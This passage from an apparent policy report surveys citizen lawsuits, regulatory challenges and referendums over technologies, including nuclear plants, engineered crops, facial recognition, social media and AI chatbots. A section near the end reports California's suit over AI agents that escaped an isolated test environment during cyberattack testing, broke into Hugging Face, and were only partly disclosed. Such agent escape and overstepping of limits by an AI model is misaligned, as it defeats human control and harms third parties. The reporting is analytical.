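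Neither plant in the 1978 case produces nuclear power today. The utility abandoned Midland in 1984, after costs had soared and buildings had begun to sink into badly compacted soil. Opponents had slowed the plant's licensing, which may have added to the cost, but they did not cause the soil problem. Vermont Yankee's owner closed it in 2014 because it was losing money.

### Engineered bacteria and alfalfa

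In the early 1980s, two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to test bacteria from which they had removed a gene that helps frost form on crops. These "ice-minus" bacteria would have been the first genetically engineered organisms deliberately released outdoors. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded genetic research at the university, approved the test in June 1983. That September the Foundation on Economic Trends, run by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued along with two other groups and two individuals.

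A judge stopped the test in May 1984, a week before it was due to begin. The D.C. Circuit upheld that order in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985) because NIH had not considered what would happen if the bacteria spread. NIH's records contained only one sentence on the subject, which a reviewer had taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. But the court lifted a wider ban on approving other releases.

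The university had objected that NEPA applies only to federal agencies, but the court replied that a judge can also stop a private party whose project cannot lawfully go ahead without federal approval. A licensing requirement therefore gives citizens a way to halt a private project by challenging the agency that approved it. But they have to wait for a definite proposal. When the same foundation sued the Army over a laboratory in Utah, a judge found the environmental assessment inadequate but refused to require a study of tests that the Army was only contemplating, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Weinberger* (1985).

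Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company with a similar product, got permits from the Environmental Protection Agency in November 1985. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986) records that a court upheld the permits in March 1986. The company sprayed a strawberry patch in April 1987, and the university planted its treated potatoes five days later. The university had settled another suit, brought by residents of the nearby town of Tulelake, by agreeing to write an environmental impact report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Potatoes Planted in 2nd Test of Altered Bacteria*.

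The university's test had taken five years to launch. The lawsuits explain only part of the delay. In *Testing The Future*, Baskin (1987) also blames confusion among federal agencies, opposition near the proposed sites and the company's unauthorised rooftop test. The research head of one biotechnology firm told Baskin that more than a handful of companies had given up such work, although an industry survey was inconclusive. Other companies changed how they prepared for tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests* describes a firm that briefed local politicians and held town meetings before it applied. Outdoor tests had resumed by then, with closer monitoring and little protest, but no company ever brought the engineered frost bacteria to market.

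Farmers later won a longer halt to a crop that was already on sale. In 2005, without writing a full impact statement, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) lifted its controls on Monsanto's Roundup Ready alfalfa, which can survive a common weedkiller. Growers of conventional alfalfa feared that bees would carry the pollen into their fields and that they would lose customers who wanted a crop free of engineered genes. They had standing to sue because this injury was financial and specific. In 2007 a judge ruled that USDA had broken NEPA, cancelled its decision and banned almost all new planting.

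The government did not appeal the finding that it had broken the law, as the law firm Dorsey (2010) points out, so the Supreme Court considered only the ban. It overturned the ban by seven votes to one in June 2010. JURIST's *Supreme Court strikes down injunction against genetically modified seed* (2010) quotes the Court's reasoning that an injunction is a "drastic and extraordinary remedy" and that cancelling the approval might have been enough to protect the growers. Monsanto still could not sell the seed freely, because the cancellation remained in place. USDA completed its impact statement in December 2010. It had considered requiring a minimum distance between engineered and conventional fields, but approved the crop without restrictions in January 2011. A further lawsuit failed, but the growers had delayed the alfalfa by almost four years.

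### Sending Europeans' data to the United States

European data protection law makes it easier for one person to start a case. Anyone can complain to a national regulator about how a company handles their data, and can go to court if the regulator does not deal with the complaint properly. In 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook was sending his data to the United States. The Irish regulator refused to investigate because the European Commission had approved such transfers. Schrems challenged the refusal, and an Irish court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

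Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, filed a complaint about Facebook's transfer of his personal data to the United States. In 2015 his case led the Court of Justice of the European Union to strike down Safe Harbor, the European Commission's arrangement with the United States for such transfers. Schrems revised his complaint, and in 2020 the Court also struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield.

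| Arrangement | In force | Protection against American surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | 2000–2015 | Very little; companies certified their own privacy practices |
| Privacy Shield | 2016–2020 | Written assurances, and an ombudsperson in the State Department |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since 2023 | A presidential order that limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and a special court for complaints |

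The transfers never stopped, because most companies switched to standard contracts each time the Court struck down an arrangement. The Court allowed these contracts in 2020 on certain conditions. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend its transfers, but the new framework took effect before the order's deadline.

The practice therefore returned in altered form, but Schrems achieved more than most NEPA claimants. The Court had found that the arrangements violated Europeans' fundamental rights. Further study could not fix that, so the United States had to make real concessions before the Commission would approve a new arrangement. The concessions may not last, because they rest on an order that a president can revoke. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Democratic members of the board that oversees parts of the system. A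 lower EU court nevertheless upheld the framework that September, in a case brought by a French member of parliament, who then appealed.

### Welfare scoring and facial recognition

The Dutch government stopped using a system called System Risk Indication (SyRI) after a lawsuit. SyRI combined tax, benefits, housing and other records to identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. Officials had used it only in poorer neighbourhoods and kept its method secret. Civil rights groups, two well-known writers and a trade union federation sued. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because people could not check how the system worked or find out whether it had flagged them.

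The government did not appeal. It had little reason to defend the system, since the Dutch press had reported that SyRI's first projects had caught no fraudsters. But in 2022 the investigative group Lighthouse Reports found that officials had continued to use an adapted version in some neighbourhoods. Parliament has since passed a broader law that lets public bodies pool data to fight crime and fraud. Critics call it "Super SyRI", although it contains more safeguards.

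In Britain, Cardiff resident Ed Bridges and the campaign group Liberty, which helped him, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in court. Police cameras had probably scanned his face while he was shopping in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. He was not on a watchlist, and the system almost immediately deleted scans of people it did not match, but the judges accepted that even a brief scan affected his right to privacy.

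Bridges lost in 2019 but won on appeal in August 2020. The Court of Appeal found that the rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where, that the force had not adequately assessed the privacy risks, and that it had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court declared the police's use of the system unlawful but did not ban the technology.

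South Wales Police rewrote its policies, commissioned tests of the software and later resumed using it. In 2025 the British government announced ten facial recognition vans for seven forces, and that December it began consulting on a dedicated law. People scanned by the cameras now have somewhat better protection, but the police use the technology much more than when Bridges sued. The ruling may have helped it spread by showing other forces how to use it lawfully.

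### The Seven County ruling

The Supreme Court made NEPA suits considerably harder to win in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. A lower court faulted the board's roughly 3,600-page impact statement for not fully studying the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. All eight participating justices disagreed with the lower court. Under the main opinion, which five of them joined, judges must defer substantially to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail. Agencies may also leave out the effects of separate projects that they do not regulate.

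The opinion also limits the remedy for a flawed impact statement. A judge should not necessarily cancel the approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a better study. The growers who sued over alfalfa would probably have struggled to meet that test, since USDA approved the crop as soon as it had completed the study.

Supporters of the ruling argue that opponents had used NEPA to hold up railways, power lines and even clean energy over trivial omissions. They are partly right, because a delay costs a developer the same whether or not the missing study was important. But many of those who sued had little other bargaining power. The ruling also makes NEPA a poor way to challenge AI. An agency that approves a power line to a data centre would probably not have to consider what the AI company trains there. In July 2025, President Trump also told agencies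 to look for ways to exempt data centre projects from full review.

### xAI's turbines near Memphis

Residents near Memphis, Tennessee, have used the Clean Air Act against xAI, the frontier developer that makes the Grok models. xAI powers its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis with gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Under the Act, a large new source of pollution needs a permit before construction. If the government does not enforce this requirement, people affected by the pollution can sue the polluter themselves, in what is called a citizen suit.

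The civil rights organisation NAACP sued the AI company xAI in April 2026 over its gas turbines in Mississippi. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, xAI installed the turbines without permits between August and December 2025. By April there were at least 27 of them, with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts, and they could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. The case also tests a decision by Mississippi's regulator, which had told xAI that the turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months.

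The federal government sided with xAI. In June, the Justice Department supported dismissing the case (Moon, 2026, *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution*). By September, it was arguing that the data centre was critical to military work (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP*). It also claimed the power to end the suit itself. Judge Debra Brown rejected that claim on 19 October, writing that no plausible reading of the act lets the government "unilaterally dismiss a citizen suit" (quoted in Earthjustice, 2026, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, a statement from the NAACP's lawyers). On 30 October, she also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the regulator's opinion does not bind the court.

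The NAACP has not yet won the case. It wants pollution controls and penalties, paid to the government, of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the judge counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day, or $1.2 billion a year. Judges usually set penalties well below the maximum, but the possibility of a large one gives xAI a reason to settle.

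A victory would probably lead to cleaner turbines, a real gain for people who breathe the air. An earlier dispute suggests this. In June 2025 the NAACP threatened to sue over turbines at xAI's first Memphis data centre, and the next month the county health department issued a permit for 15 of them. A victory would not restrict what xAI trains, although losing 495 megawatts for even a few months could slow the company.

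### What a licensing law would add

Citizens have almost no official decisions to challenge about frontier AI itself, because developers don't need any American authority's approval to train or release a model. The closest thing to an approval is New York's consent to a developer submitting its risk summaries on a different schedule, and overturning that consent would change only when the state receives them.

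Government use of AI is easier to challenge in court, as the Dutch and British cases show. In 2018 an Arkansas judge stopped the state from using an algorithm that had cut disabled people's hours of home care, because officials had not given the public proper notice of the change. The state replaced it with another assessment system the following year. Such lawsuits can make an agency change or drop an AI product. This affects the developer's contract with the agency but not how the developer builds its next model.

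A law that required a licence before training would give citizens much more to challenge in court. Under Sanders and Casar's ban bill, for example, companies would need a new agency's approval before they developed advanced AI. Opponents could sue on the grounds that the agency had ignored a danger or skipped a required test. As in the ice-minus case, a judge could stop the developer as well as the agency. Even a temporary halt might matter more than it did for reactors, because a developer that lost a year would fall several models behind its competitors.

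Standing would be a serious obstacle to lawsuits over AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally presumes that people who live within 50 miles of a proposed reactor have standing in its licensing hearings, but AI models have no comparable group of nearby residents. If a model endangers everyone, a court may regard the risk as too general or too speculative for any one person to sue over. Some judges have accepted small risks spread over many people as grounds for standing. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide, because an expert's estimates implied that two to four of its nearly 500,000 members would develop skin cancer. Three years later, however, the Supreme Court refused to rely on the statistical likelihood that some member of a large organisation would suffer harm. No comparable estimate exists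 for the risk from a single training run, and the developer would hold most of the evidence needed to produce one.

Congress could reduce these problems by writing the licensing law with lawsuits in mind. It could require a public hearing, make developers disclose their test results to challengers, and forbid training until any court case was over. It could not remove the constitutional requirement that plaintiffs show an injury, but it could let states sue, and courts have sometimes been more willing to hear them. Challengers would also have to overcome judges' deference to agencies on technical questions and to the government on national security. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training before the Navy had finished its environmental impact statement, because the Court gave more weight to military readiness than to possible harm to whales. The government's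 argument about xAI's turbines suggests that it would make the same case for a frontier model.

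## Lawsuits against companies for harm

People harmed by a technology can often sue the company that made it, even if no public body approved or used the product. A court can order the company to pay and sometimes to change what it does. Most of these suits rely on tort law, which requires people and companies to compensate those they wrongfully injure. Tort law is much older than AI, so the first people to sue over chatbots did not need new legislation.

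### What a claimant must prove

The most common tort is negligence. A claimant has to show four things:

- Duty: the company had to take reasonable care towards people like the claimant.
- Breach: it took less care than a reasonable company would have.
- Causation: its lack of care led to the harm.
- Damage: the claimant suffered a loss that the law recognises, such as an injury, a death or lost money.

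American law also allows suits over defective products. The claimant must show that the design was unreasonably dangerous or that the company gave too little warning, and that this caused harm. In many states, the claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

When the harm is psychological, causation tends to be the hardest part to prove. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury heard the case of a 20-year-old woman who blamed Instagram and YouTube for her depression. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the companies pointed to abuse at home and to her therapist's notes, which never mentioned social media as a factor. The jury still found for her, partly because she had to prove only that the platforms were a "substantial factor" in her troubles, not the sole cause.

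Lawsuits also give citizens access to a company's internal records. In discovery, the stage before trial, each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. The Los Angeles jury read the line "we must bring them in as tweens", about teenagers, in a Meta document. Another document showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Minnesota's suit against the tobacco industry, which ended in 1998, put millions of pages of company documents into a public archive that researchers still use. But judges often let companies keep documents secret before trial, and if a case settles, the public may never see them.

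People without money can sue because American lawyers often work for a contingency fee, which means they take a share of the winnings (typically about a third) and get nothing if the case fails. Each side normally pays its own lawyers, so a claimant who loses does not have to pay the company's. Contingency lawyers avoid cases where the likely award is small. Class actions partly solve this by letting a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, which can combine millions of small claims into one large one.

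### When liability changes a design

A company that cared only about profit would change a design if the change cost less than the liability it avoided. Its expected liability is roughly the number of people harmed, multiplied by the share who sue, the share of plaintiffs who win, and the average payment.

Suppose a product seriously harms 10,000 people, 2 per cent of them sue, 30 per cent of those win, and each winner gets $2 million. The company can expect to pay 60 people a total of $120 million. If a safer design would cost $50 million and prevent all the injuries, the company saves $70 million by adopting it. But if only 0.5 per cent sue, expected liability falls to $30 million, and the safer design would cost the company more than it saves, even though the existing product harms just as many people.

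Real companies also worry about legal fees, publicity and what their insurers will charge, but managers may give less weight to a judgment that will arrive after they have left. The example mainly shows that the share of victims who sue matters as much as the size of the awards. Legislators can raise that share by giving people the right to sue for a fixed sum without proving a loss.

### Illinois's biometric privacy law

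Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get people's written consent before collecting scans of their faces or fingerprints. Anyone whose rights a company violates under the Act can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted intentionally or recklessly, and can recover legal fees. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court confirmed that claimants do not have to show any injury beyond the violation itself.

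In 2015 several Illinois users sued Facebook under the state's biometric privacy law over a feature that recognised faces in photographs and suggested whom to tag. The class had nearly seven million members, so even the lower of the law's two damages amounts, $1,000 per person, would have come to almost $7 billion. Facebook first agreed to pay $550 million, then raised its offer to $650 million after the judge questioned whether the first amount was enough. The judge approved the settlement in February 2021, and people who filed a claim got more than $300 each.

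That November, Facebook shut down the feature worldwide and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people, which went well beyond the settlement. The lawsuit was not the only cause, though it was the pressure with the clearest financial cost. Facebook cited public concern and uncertain regulation, and federal regulators had also been pressing it over privacy. Meta, as the company is now called, resumed some use of facial recognition in 2024 to detect scam advertisements and help people recover accounts.

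Texas has a similar law, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and none did until 2022, after Facebook had settled in Illinois and closed the feature. Meta then agreed to pay $1.4 billion, which Fox Business' *Facebook parent Meta settles Texas lawsuit for $1.4B* describes as the largest sum a single state had won in a lawsuit. An official can evidently win more money than a class of private claimants, but those in Illinois sued seven years earlier.

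The Illinois law also limited whom Clearview AI could sell to. Clearview had copied billions of photographs from websites and let police forces search them by face. The ACLU and groups representing people such as survivors of domestic violence sued in 2020. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to offer its database to most private companies and individuals nationwide. It also agreed not to sell to state and local agencies in Illinois, including the police, for five years. Clearview kept its photographs and could still sell to federal agencies and to police in other states, its main customers.

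In a separate class action for damages, Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the claimants accepted a 23 per cent stake in the company. The settlement gives people who had objected to Clearview's business a financial interest in its growth. A judge approved the settlement in 2025.

Legislators can weaken a right to sue as well as create one. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that each fingerprint scan taken without consent was a separate violation of the state's biometric privacy law, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe $17 billion for scanning its employees' fingerprints. After businesses lobbied for a change, Illinois limited damages in 2024 to one payment per person.

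### The social media verdicts

The woman in the Los Angeles case had no such statute to rely on. She also had to avoid Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields online services from liability for what their users post. Her lawyers therefore argued that the platforms were defective products. They blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications, which the companies had designed and which worked the same way whatever people posted.

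On 25 March 2026 the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70 per cent of the blame to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube, which Google owns. Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that the jury split the punitive damages in the same proportions, so Meta owes $4.2 million in total and YouTube $1.8 million. The article describes the companies' breach as a failure to warn of the risks.

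The trial was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. About 2,000 other claims were pending. If every claimant won $6 million, the companies would owe $12 billion. Meta's share would be $8.4 billion, about two weeks of its 2025 revenue.

The real figure will almost certainly differ from $12 billion. Many claimants have weaker evidence or milder injuries, some will lose or withdraw, and most of the rest will probably settle for less than a jury might award. An appeal court could also reject the legal theory behind the claims. But the total could also rise, because people can still file new claims and a school district may claim far more than one teenager. The $12 billion is therefore a maximum only for the claims pending in March, and only if no later jury makes a larger award.

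The judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). YouTube said it would appeal too. No second Los Angeles jury has reached a verdict, because the next claimants dropped their cases or settled. By 30 October, Meta, TikTok and YouTube had settled with both teenagers in the next trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Snap, the last defendant, then settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

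The Los Angeles verdict awarded money but did not require changes to the apps. State governments obtained design changes through their own lawsuits.

| Suit | Payment by Meta | Required changes | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety | $375 million from a jury in March, $567 million from a judge in August | Monthly time limit, warnings, hidden "like" counts, limits on adults' contact with children | Meta said it would appeal |
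| Nearly all states, teenagers' mental health | $12.2 billion to $17.1 billion | Daily time limit, overnight block, age checks, independent auditor | Settled in August |

New Mexico's lawyers persuaded a jury that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms. A judge then separately ruled that the company was also a public nuisance (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*). A public nuisance interferes with a right that the whole community shares, and the traditional examples are blocked roads and foul air. The judge compared Meta's platforms to factories and the harm to children to their pollution (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The order lasts five years (Sinkewicz, 2026, *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*), but it applies only to children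 in New Mexico and sets no deadline for introducing the child safeguards it requires.

The larger settlement came in a case that the states filed in 2023. Meta settled less than ten days into the trial and admitted no wrongdoing. By default, users under 18 will be limited to two hours a day, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m., according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Only a parent can lift these limits. A federal judge approved the deal for the 29 states before her, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported.

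Neither outcome restricted infinite scroll, one of the features central to the Los Angeles case. The New Mexico judge declined to restrict it or autoplay because other platforms used them, and restricting only Meta would have put it at a competitive disadvantage. The settlement has a similar weakness. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the daily limit will fall to one hour, and Meta will owe the last $5 billion or so, only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable terms. Frontier AI developers also argue that one company cannot hold back alone, so a judge might likewise decline to restrict only one of them.

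A settlement can include terms that a court could not order. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that critics of the Meta settlement complained that some of its terms would have been unconstitutional if a law or a judge had imposed them. Meta accepted the terms to end the case, but the public may learn little about whether they work because the states must keep the auditor's reports confidential.

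Individual claimants deserve some of the credit for these changes. Their win in Los Angeles, five months before Meta settled with the states, showed that jurors would accept the argument about design. But the states had begun their case long before that verdict, and the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, attributed the settlement to evidence from the states' own trial and to pending legislation in California. Meta would quite possibly have settled with the states even if the Los Angeles jury had found for the companies, though probably for less.

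The cost may also be too low to change Meta's business. The payments run over ten years, so even the full $17.1 billion averages $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue. In October, however, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case over what it had told Facebook users about privacy and hate speech. Meta said it would appeal. If the penalty is upheld, companies will have to take suits by a single small state much more seriously.

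### Deaths linked to chatbots

Families have used the same theory against AI companies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide that February after months of intense conversations with one of these chatbots. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

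Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the case go ahead, including claims that the app was a defective product. In November the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. As a result, no appeals court ruled on whether chatbot output is protected speech, and future plaintiffs will have to argue the question again.

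Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT, which Adam first used for homework, encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI cut short its safety testing of the model, GPT-4o, to launch ahead of Google. If a court accepted the allegation about testing, liability would extend to how a developer tests a model before releasing it. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death.

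On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it would soon introduce parental controls, and it did so a month later. It also announced a system to estimate users' ages and said it would send some sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before answering. The company had probably been working on some of this already, but the timing makes it likely that the suit and the heavy press coverage of it led OpenAI to make the changes sooner.

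Officials then added to the pressure. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, met OpenAI's Sam Altman and said he was "encouraged" by the company's response. Bonta had unusual influence because OpenAI wanted to restructure and his office supervises charities in the state. That September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer protection law, opened an inquiry. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected children. Such an inquiry cannot impose penalties, but the commission can use what it learns to bring a case.

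These families changed widely used products within months, faster than any legislature acted. The changes concern how released chatbots treat vulnerable users. Developers remain free to train more capable models, and the changes may make that easier by removing a source of public anger. In November 2026, OpenAI still faced several suits over users who had become delusional, died by suicide or committed violent crimes (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

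### Pirated books and Musk's late claim

Authors have had more effect on training data. Three writers sued Anthropic in 2024 for using their books without permission. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that downloading millions of pirated copies to build a library was not. The judge then let the writers represent a class of authors and publishers.

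Copyright law, like the Illinois statute, sets damages in advance. A court can award between $750 and $150,000 per work, with the highest sums for wilful infringement. The class covered about 480,000 works, so Anthropic could have owed between $360 million and $72 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and to destroy the pirated files.

That was a large sum for a company that had just raised $13 billion, and it gives developers a strong reason not to download pirated books. But Anthropic kept its models, and under the fair-use ruling developers can legally train on the same books if they buy a copy of each. The suit made one kind of training data more expensive without limiting how much a company may train.

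Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had put $38 million into the organisation, sued it, accusing its leaders of betraying its purpose as a non-profit and seeking Sam Altman's removal from the board. After a three-week trial, an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims on 18 May 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

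Musk's case differs from the others because he is the world's richest man and could pay for any lawyer. He still could not overcome a missed filing deadline, but his money paid for discovery and a public trial. At the trial, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, disclosed a stake worth about $30 billion, and former directors testified about why they had dismissed Altman in 2023. An ordinary citizen who thought OpenAI had abandoned its mission could not have got that far, because American courts generally leave enforcement of a charity's purpose to the attorney general, with exceptions for people such as directors and some donors.

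### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. AI agents, which are programs that act with little human direction, escaped from an environment that was meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the complaint as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

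The complaint makes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards while assuring the public that it was careful. Bonta's office says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The second claim is that the testing is a public nuisance because it endangers infrastructure, institutions and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

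Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop these practices and remove the danger. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, repay money people lost, and pay up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities in the case, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. They could be far higher if the court counted every person the company misled. The orders matter more than the penalties, because a judge could in principle tell OpenAI how to isolate and monitor its models before it tests them.

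OpenAI replied that the suit appears to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Its objection to selective enforcement is fair but a weak defence, since other companies' failures would not make OpenAI's testing safe. OpenAI's openness after July is more relevant, although Bonta disputes it. According to Smalley, the complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

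Private claimants would struggle to bring such a case. Under the Unfair Competition Law they must have lost money or property, and in a nuisance suit they must have suffered a special injury that the general public did not. Few people suffered either kind of harm from the break-in. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and OpenAI said that its own customers' data was unaffected. An attorney general can sue on behalf of the public without showing a personal loss. The office can also subpoena information before it sues, as Bonta's did on 30 September, whereas a private claimant normally has to file a case first.

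These powers let Bonta challenge testing and internal use, which California's frontier AI law leaves largely to the developer. It is less clear whether the suit counts as citizen influence, since voters elect the attorney general but do not choose the cases. Still, officials of both parties seem to see public demand for such suits. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI and Altman in June over harm to consumers.

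The New Mexico ruling is encouraging for California because the judge applied public nuisance law to the design of a digital product. Judges elsewhere have been more sceptical. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids in 2021, reasoning that the doctrine did not cover the sale of a lawful product. California's courts have been more receptive. In 2017 they upheld a nuisance verdict against makers of lead paint, in a case that began in 2000 and was settled in 2019.

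### Why liability fits catastrophic risk badly

Compensation normally comes after harm. For most products this is tolerable, because the company learns of the danger from the first injuries, and compensation for those injuries funds the lawsuits that protect later customers. Compensating people afterward does not work for a disaster so large that nobody can sue or no company can pay.

Even a smaller disaster could cause more damage than a developer is worth. Suppose a training run has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society would benefit from precautions costing up to that amount. But a company worth $1.5 trillion cannot lose more than that, so its expected liability is only $150 million. A profit-seeking company would therefore not spend $500 million to remove the risk.

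*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay in advance for the risk it had imposed on everyone. The Hugging Face break-in looks like such a case. Someone would still need a valid claim, and a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. Most states also reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so courts could not simply adopt the proposal under current law.

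A risk that falls on everyone also has no obvious claimant, so standing is as much of an obstacle in these lawsuits as in suits against agencies. The coalition that asked a court in November 2026 to halt AI development will presumably face it too.

Lawsuits are slow as well. The Facebook case took nearly six years from the first complaint to the approval of the settlement, and the states' case against Meta took three. A frontier model may be out of use by the time a jury hears a case about it. An injunction can come sooner, but judges rarely grant one before trial unless the harm is imminent and the claimant is likely to win.

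Companies can also keep many disputes out of court. OpenAI's terms for American consumers, for example, send most disputes to private arbitration and rule out class actions, and the Supreme Court upheld such clauses in 2011. These clauses do not bind attorneys general or people who never accepted the terms, but they can stop large numbers of users with small losses from combining their claims, and so reduce the share who sue.

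Congress could close this channel entirely by preempting state law, because torts, the Illinois statute and both of Bonta's claims all rest on state law. An earlier version of the moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025 would have lasted ten years. The California Attorney General's Office says Bonta wrote several letters urging Congress to drop the moratorium. Newer proposals might spare general laws on fraud and injury while preempting those written for AI. If so, people could still sue over a chatbot that had harmed their child. Suits over how a company tests or trains its models would be more vulnerable, because a judge might treat a court order on testing or training as state AI regulation.

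## Ballot measures, elections and local permits

If the law gives voters a binding vote on a power station or a data centre, they can reject it simply because they do not want it. A local council has much the same freedom when a developer asks it to change the rules for a piece of land. Someone who sues over a technology, by contrast, has to show that a company or an agency broke the law.

### Which votes bind

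The legal effect of a vote depends on its form.

| Form | Who starts it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Citizens, by collecting signatures for a law they have drafted | Becomes law if voters approve it |
| Referendum | Citizens by petition, or the legislature itself | Confirms or cancels a law that a legislature or council has passed |
| Recall | Citizens, by petition | Removes an official before the term ends |
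| Advisory question | Usually a council or legislature | Tells officials what voters think, but officials may ignore it |
| Zoning decision | A developer, by applying | Allows or forbids a project on a particular site |

Local councils usually decide zoning cases, but citizens can speak at the hearing, vote out the councillors and, in some states, force a referendum on the council's decision. The council has the most freedom when a project needs new zoning. If the project fits the existing rules, the council may have to approve it.

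About half of American states allow initiatives, but there is no national initiative, so a federal law on AI has to come from Congress. Most proposed initiatives also never reach the ballot. Californians have filed 2,152 since 1911, according to *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025). Of these, 401 reached the ballot and about 140 passed, which is 35 per cent of those voted on and 6.5 per cent of those filed.

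### The Austrian vote on Zwentendorf

In 1978 Austria's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, was complete but had not started up. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's government passed a law allowing the plant to run and put the law to a referendum on 5 November. Just under 50.5 per cent voted no, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. The plant never started up. Parliament banned nuclear power that December and wrote the ban into the constitution in 1999.

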